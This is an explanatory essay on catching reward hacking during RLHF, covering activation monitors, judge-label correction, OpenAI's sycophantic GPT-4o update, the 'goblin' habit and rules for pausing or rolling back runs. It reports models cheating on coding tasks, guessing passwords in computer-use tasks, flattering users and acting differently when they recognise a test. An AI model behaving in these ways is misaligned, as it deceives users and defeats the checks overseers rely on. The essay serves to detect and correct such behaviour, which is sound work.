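Developers can accidentally train against a model's chain of thought, which is its written reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The error also affected two other models and went unnoticed for a long time. A team that relies on a reasoning monitor should check that its reward code never receives the reasoning.

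### Monitors that read internal activations

Some monitors read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) trained one version of a model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward exploitation. They trained simple classifiers to tell the two versions' activations apart. The classifiers gave each word or part of a word a probability of exploitation, and the monitor averaged these probabilities over the whole answer.

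The team tested the monitor on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Its F1 score, which combines the share of exploits caught with the share of alarms that were correct, ranged from 0.76 to 1.00. But GPT-4o supplied the labels treated as correct, so the score measures agreement with another automatic judge and may hide errors they share.

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar monitor for an 8-billion-parameter coding model, trained to recognise attempts to cheat whether or not they worked. This suits an early warning, because a method of cheating that fails now may work later in training. Combined with simple features of the finished code, the monitor reached an average AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.997 and added only 8 milliseconds. To get enough examples, the team used prompts that encouraged cheating. Under a neutral prompt, the model cheated in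 0.9% of 4,000 attempts.

Activation monitors need direct access to the policy, which a developer has, and they add little computation. Their errors should differ from the reward model's, because the monitors don't depend on how convincing an answer looks. However, both of these monitors were trained on labelled examples of cheating, and a new habit in a chat assistant, such as answering every question twice, has no labelled examples until someone notices it.

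Internal states can also reveal things that raters can't see in the text. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic's automated review of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal states linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. In the same post, cheema argues that Anthropic says too little about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. If a policy behaves differently when it recognises a test, human ratings of its answers to test prompts may not reflect how it behaves elsewhere.

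### Correcting many judge labels with a few human ones

An LLM judge can label thousands of pairs, but its win rate may be biased. The team wants human labels as its standard but has fewer of them. Prediction-powered inference (Angelopoulos et al., 2023) combines the two sets of labels.

People and the judge both label n randomly chosen pairs, and the judge alone labels N more. The estimated win rate is

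W = H + λ (J_N − J_n)

Here H is the human win rate on the n pairs, J_n is the judge's win rate on the same pairs, and J_N is the judge's win rate on the other N pairs. The weight λ controls how much the judge's labels affect the estimate.

In an invented example, people prefer the policy in 66% of 400 pairs. The judge prefers it in 74% of those pairs, but in only 71% of 10,000 others. This suggests that the 400 pairs happened to favour the policy slightly. With λ = 0.45, the estimate is

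W = 66% + 0.45 × (71% − 74%) ≈ 64.7%

The judge's general bias towards the policy has little effect on the result. If the judge overrates the policy by 8 points on both sets of pairs, the subtraction removes those 8 points. The corrected win rate describes the whole pool of prompts, so the team should calculate the reward model's predicted win rate over the same pool.

The number of human labels saved depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's choices and people's. With the best value of λ, the variance of the estimate is

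Var(W) = ( σ_H² / n ) × [ 1 − ρ² × N / (N + n) ]

where σ_H² is the variance of a single human label. If N is much larger than n, the term in brackets is close to 1 − ρ², and the team needs that fraction of the human labels it would otherwise need.

When two raters choose each side about equally often, Cohen's kappa is close to their correlation. GPT-5-nano's kappa of about 0.45 therefore gives ρ² ≈ 0.20, a saving of about a fifth.

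| Correlation between judge and people | Human labels needed instead of 400 | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 364 | 9% |
| 0.45 | 319 | 20% |
| 0.53 | 288 | 28% |
| 0.70 | 204 | 49% |
| 0.90 | 76 | 81% |

The correlation between the paper's two annotators was about 0.53. So even if a judge predicted one person's choices as well as another person could, it would save only about 28% of the labels, because people's choices on single pairs are noisy and no judge can predict the noise.

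The choice of λ matters when the judge is this weak. If the human and judge labels have equal variance and N is large, setting λ = 1 multiplies the variance of the estimate by 2(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.45 this factor is 1.1, so the team would do slightly better to ignore the judge than to use λ = 1.

At 30 cents a comparison, saving 81 labels is worth about $24 per check, which hardly justifies the extra complexity. The method is more worthwhile when the raters are doctors or lawyers, or when a better judge is available.

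The method also needs new human labels at each checkpoint, so a team can't use it to skip human checks. Suppose the judge overrates the policy by 5 points at step 1,000 and by 20 points at step 5,000, after the policy has learned to exploit it. A correction measured at step 1,000 would leave a 15-point error in the later result. The correlation may also be lower on exploited outputs, so the method would save fewer labels just when the policy is getting worse. And because it estimates what people would say, it can't correct people's own mistakes.

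### Where people are still needed

Automatic review can complement human review, as it did in Anthropic's training of Mythos 5.1, where classifiers screened samples of training episodes from every step. On a large family of coding tasks, the classifiers detected rewarded cheating in about 0.06% of episodes. Someone who read 400 random episodes would have had a 79% chance of finding no such cheating, so people would have had to read an impractical number of episodes to measure a rate this low.

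But manual review revealed a problem in tasks where the model operated a computer through its screen. Some of these tasks showed a login page without providing a password, so training rewarded the model for guessing one. Anthropic says classifiers are often unsure what counts as an exploit in such complex tasks. It then audited all the computer-use tasks and found that about half rewarded exploits or left room for them. It removed those tasks from future runs until it could improve them.

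The classifiers could count a known behaviour, but people had to decide that guessing passwords was unacceptable. Similarly, a developer has to decide what tone or level of detail it wants from a chat assistant before any program can measure either. A team also needs outside reviewers, since Anthropic reports that external evaluators caught some recent incidents its own evaluations had missed.

In RLHF, people still need to measure the human win rate, read outputs for new faults and decide which faults matter. Once they identify a fault, a program can search for it in every later output and trigger an extra human check if the fault becomes more common. People should also label a random sample of all outputs, including those no program has flagged, because reviewing only flagged outputs would not reveal what the programs miss.

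## What should happen when reviewers and the reward model disagree?

Before OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, some of its expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. But the automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, a decision that its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) calls wrong.

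The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

Nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on tests, and no deployment evaluation tracked it. OpenAI had also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company's A/B tests also use thumbs ratings, so a model that had learned to please users in the moment was likely to do well in them. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback.

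OpenAI then announced several changes to its process:

- Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch even when the A/B results look good and the only evidence is testers' impressions.
- Spot checks and interactive testing count for more in the final decision.
- The deployment process includes sycophancy evaluations.
- Some updates go first to users who volunteer to test them.

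The software developer Willison (2025) argued that OpenAI's biggest mistake was to let automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the expert testers. That seems fair, but the A/B tests also recorded people's preferences, so a policy of trusting people over metrics wouldn't have resolved the disagreement. The expert testers judged the model against OpenAI's written principles for its behaviour, while users reacted to the answers they got.

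OpenAI ran this check before release, on a model that combined many separately tested changes, so the case can't show how well checks work during a training run. But a team running checks during training also has to decide how much weight to give a worry that nobody has measured. A good result from the same kind of feedback that training optimised shouldn't override that worry. The team's choice is also easier than OpenAI's was, because it can pause a run for a day without delaying a product that is ready for release.

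### Finding the cause

A prediction gap or a fall in the win rate can have several causes other than exploitation. The team should test for those first, because most of the tests take little effort.

| Possible cause | Test | Sign that this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts or settings | Score the raters' own pairs with the reward model, and compare the settings used at each check | Most of the disagreement disappears |
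| A change in the raters' standards | Have the current raters judge pairs from an old check again | The old win rate changes too |
| Chance | Repeat the comparison on new prompts | The second result looks normal |
| A reward model that exaggerates every difference | Compare its predictions with people's choices on held-out comparisons of early outputs | It is overconfident there as well |
| Exploitation of a particular feature | Compare answers to the same prompt with and without the feature | The reward model favours the feature more than people do |

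In an invented example, the policy's win rate against the initial model falls from 72% at step 3,000 to 64% at step 4,000. When the current raters judge the step 3,000 pairs again, they prefer the policy only 65% of the time. Most of the fall therefore comes from a change in the raters' judgments, and returning to the step 3,000 checkpoint would achieve little. In Anthropic's 2022 project, Bai and colleagues rescored the conversations and found that a difference between them accounted for part of the gap.

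OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced ChatGPT's frequent use of the word "goblin" to its training reward. Use of the word rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins asked colleagues to include them in an investigation of verbal habits, but the numbers didn't look alarming. The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time the company found that its optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere.

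The company then compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs from the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for outputs that mentioned the creatures. If the tasks had differed, the difference in scores might only have reflected higher rewards on tasks where such words are common.

OpenAI removed that reward signal and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it had the habit too, so the company had to suppress it with an instruction in the prompt. The habit had also spread to answers without the Nerdy personality, even though the reward applied only to answers with that personality. A team looking for an exploit should therefore also sample prompts where the reward doesn't seem to encourage it.

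People can also rate a policy higher than the reward model predicts. This may mean that the policy has improved in a way the reward model can't detect, or that it has learned to please or mislead the raters. A team that investigates only when people's ratings are lower than predicted would miss cases where the policy has learned to please or mislead them.

### Stopping or going back

If people's ratings really have fallen, the simplest response is to stop training and return to an earlier checkpoint. The team loses only the training done since that checkpoint. It should choose the checkpoint by human ratings and confirm the choice on new prompts. If two checkpoints' ratings are too close to tell apart, the earlier one is safer because the policy has had less time to exploit the reward model.

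Going back to an earlier checkpoint doesn't repair the reward model. If the policy resumes training against the same reward, it will probably learn the same exploit again. Stopping at the earlier checkpoint is enough only if that checkpoint is good enough to use as it is.

### Strengthening the KL penalty

There is only weak evidence for strengthening the KL penalty, which seems like a milder remedy. In the simulated runs described earlier, Gao and colleagues found that a stronger penalty acted like stopping early and did not improve quality at a given KL. It raised the reward model's score at a given KL, which widened the gap between that score and the gold score. A team that strengthens the penalty could therefore see a larger prediction gap without any change in quality.

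A short calculation shows why the penalty leaves an exploit in place. If training fully maximised the penalised reward, the policy would be

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose padding an answer adds 1 to its score. Training to the optimum would multiply the odds of the padded version over the plain one by e^(1/β), where β is the coefficient of the KL penalty. That is about 485 million with β = 0.05 and about 22,000 with β = 0.10, so doubling the penalty still leaves a policy that nearly always pads. Real runs stop well short of this optimum, but the penalty limits useful changes as well as padding.

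Some later experiments, including Coste and colleagues' work with ensembles, found more benefit from a KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested reference resets, which periodically replace the initial model in the penalty with the current policy. Resets performed better than a fixed penalty or one that weakened over time, again as scored by a gold reward model. The paper suggests that resets keep the policy close to the good region it found before the last reset. But if the policy has already learned an exploit, a reset would make the penalty preserve the exploit, so a team should reset only to a checkpoint that people have approved.

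### Retraining the reward model

Collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the reward model changes what the policy learns to do. Roughly once a week, Bai and colleagues used their best policy to collect new comparisons, mixed these with the old ones, trained new reward models and then trained new policies against them. Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's outputs less varied, they showed crowdworkers several checkpoints from different stages of training at the same time.

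In the equal-data experiment described earlier, each reward model was trained on about 44,000 comparisons. Crowdworkers preferred the policy whose reward model was trained on a mixture of old and new comparisons, so the gain didn't come from having more data. The mixture drew equally on the early models, best-of-N sampling and recently trained policies. People's choices became harder to predict as the models improved. The team's latest reward model correctly predicted 74% of choices on comparisons from the early models and 67% on those from the recent policies.

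Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit of repeated retraining. Suppose the policy moves a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Every round covers d/k, so the total gain in quality is

R = k × (d/k) × [ α − β ln(d/k) ] = d (α − β ln d) + βd ln k

Here β is the coefficient from their formula, not the KL penalty. The extra gain from retraining is βd ln k. With the earlier invented values of α = 0.45 and β = 0.15, a single round gives a win rate of 75% at d = 7.4. Over the same distance, two rounds would give 87%, three 91% and four 93%. The α term doesn't change, so retraining would not remove the part of the gap that comes from ordinary noise in the scores.

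These figures are optimistic. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, so each new reward model must be as reliable near its starting policy as the first one was. That could require as many new labels each time. The formula also assumes distances add up across rounds, and Gao and colleagues expected it to fail when the rounds become very short.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated reward model retraining in simulation. They used a 410-million-parameter policy, much smaller reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. In each of four rounds, they collected preferences on 1,000 instructions, trained a reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. The gap between the trained and gold reward models' scores generally narrowed from round to round, but for most methods the gains shrank after the third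 round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

Wolf and colleagues found that training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked better than using only the latest ones. Starting each new policy from the initial model was the most reliable choice. When they continued from the previous round's policy, it over-optimised again in the second round and didn't recover. Starting partway between those two models gave steady improvement but couldn't rescue the most over-optimised runs.

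A team may not always have to start again. The policies that failed to recover had all trained for a fixed number of steps, and nobody had chosen a good checkpoint to continue from. Wolf and colleagues say that early stopping matters more when training continues from an earlier policy.

Retraining can even make matters worse. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) found that when a policy produces the data that will train its next reward model, the feedback loop can reinforce the errors the policy exploits, especially if the reward model is too small to represent what people want. Their clearest demonstration was a toy problem with a tiny reward model trained on only the 50 most recent samples. They also tested a correction to the reward on a 1-billion-parameter language model. In comparisons scored by an LLM judge, the version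 that needs no extra labels to choose between answers had a small advantage, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties.

Comparing the current policy's answers with those of an earlier checkpoint can reduce this danger. People's choices in these comparisons provide information about whether padding is good, which is missing if both answers in every new pair are padded. Human checks already produce such comparisons.

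A team that can't afford new labels can reuse its old ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reweights the existing comparisons to make the reward model more accurate on the current policy's outputs, and its policy reached a higher final reward than one trained with standard PPO. Reweighting can't help much with a new behaviour that appears in none of the old comparisons.

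### Should the next label go to checking or to retraining?

The first few hundred labels are more useful for checking than for training. With 400 independent comparisons, the team can measure a 70% win rate with a standard error of 2.3 points. Adding the same 400 to a training set of 44,000 would increase it by less than 1%. Aouad and colleagues' estimate implies that this would extend the useful range of optimisation by only 0.009 nats, although fresh comparisons should help more because they cover outputs the reward model hasn't seen.

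Increasing the check from 400 comparisons to 4,000 would reduce the standard error to 0.7 points, which would rarely change the decision. Once the team knows that the policy is exploiting the reward model, the other 3,600 labels are more useful for retraining that model. The team would probably need to add them to the existing data, because Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance.

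Labels collected during training may be much more useful than labels collected beforehand. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind method that keeps updating both the reward model and the policy as new labels arrive. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched the performance of ordinary RLHF with 200,000. The method also estimates the reward model's uncertainty and picks informative comparisons, so continual updating may account for only part of the reduction in labels.

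*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Haytham M., 2026) saves human labels by requesting them only where an ensemble of reward models disagrees, and uses the ensemble's predictions as labels elsewhere. This suits retraining, but a win rate from the human-labelled pairs would describe only the uncertain cases. If every model in the ensemble overrates padding, reviewers may never be asked about it. A team using such a method therefore still needs a random sample for its checks.

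The same label can be used for both training and evaluation if the team plans for it, as when Meta's annotators compared new and old versions of Llama 2-Chat. The annotators wrote new prompts, so the models couldn't have trained on them. Meta also varied the temperature to make the answers more diverse, which helps training but can make versions harder to compare. A team could fix the temperature for a random part of each batch and calculate the win rate and prediction gap from that part before training on it. Meta also held back 1,000 comparisons from each batch to test its reward models, which would be sensible here too.

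After retraining the reward model, the team should use it to rescore the saved checkpoints. The old and new scores aren't comparable, so without rescoring, a smaller prediction gap might reflect only a change of scale.

### When the check becomes a target

Each time a team uses the human win rate to choose a checkpoint, a KL penalty or a reward model, it selects for whatever raises that win rate, including luck. If ten versions all have a true win rate of 70% and each gets 400 comparisons, the best result will be about 73.5% on average. With 50 versions it will be about 75%. In a new set of comparisons, the chosen version will win about 70% on average.

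New comparisons won't correct a mistake that the raters make consistently. Suppose differences in real quality and flattery have equal, independent effects on the win rates of 50 versions. By the earlier formula for noisy scores, half of the expected gain from choosing the winner will come from flattery. The same raters will prefer that version again, so the result will look reliable.

Choosing among 50 versions applies much less optimisation pressure than reinforcement learning does, but a long project involves many such choices. To measure the effect, the team can keep a second group of raters whose results never influence development. If the model's win rate keeps rising with the first group but not with the second, the team has begun to optimise for the first group's ratings. The second group should include people who know what the developer wants, as OpenAI's expert testers did, because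 a new group of ordinary users may share the first group's taste for flattery.

### A rule written before the run

A team that decides what to do only after seeing the results can always find a reason to continue. It is better to write the rule in advance and name the person who can stop the run. The company training the customer assistant might use this one, with invented thresholds:

| Result | Action |
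|---|---|
| A reader finds the same exploit in a quarter of the outputs, or any dangerous advice | The engineer on duty pauses the run immediately |
| The win rate against the previous checkpoint passes the alarm limit | Pause and look for the cause. If the fall is real, return to the best earlier checkpoint and retrain the reward model |
| The prediction gap exceeds 10 points and three standard errors, but the human win rate is still rising | Continue, look for the cause before the next check and start collecting fresh comparisons |
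| The gap is that large and the human win rate hasn't risen for two checks | Stop and retrain the reward model |
| An expert reader thinks something is wrong, whatever the numbers show | Turn the worry into a question for raters, and don't release the checkpoint until someone has answered it |

In the earlier example, the assistant begins to answer every question twice, and the checkpoint from step 5,350 wins only 39% of 300 comparisons with the one from step 5,000. That is nearly four standard errors below 50%, so the company pauses the run. The company confirms that the prompts, settings and raters haven't changed, then compares answers with and without the repetition. People prefer the single answer, but the reward model scores the repeated one higher.

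The company returns to step 5,000, collects 3,000 comparisons that include both kinds of answer, and retrains the reward model on the old and new data together. At 30 cents each, the labels cost $900. Given Wolf and colleagues' results, restarting from the initial model would be the cautious choice, but it would discard five days of training. Since people still rated the step 5,000 checkpoint well, the company could reasonably resume from there, read outputs every 100 steps at first, and restart from the initial model only if the repetition returns.
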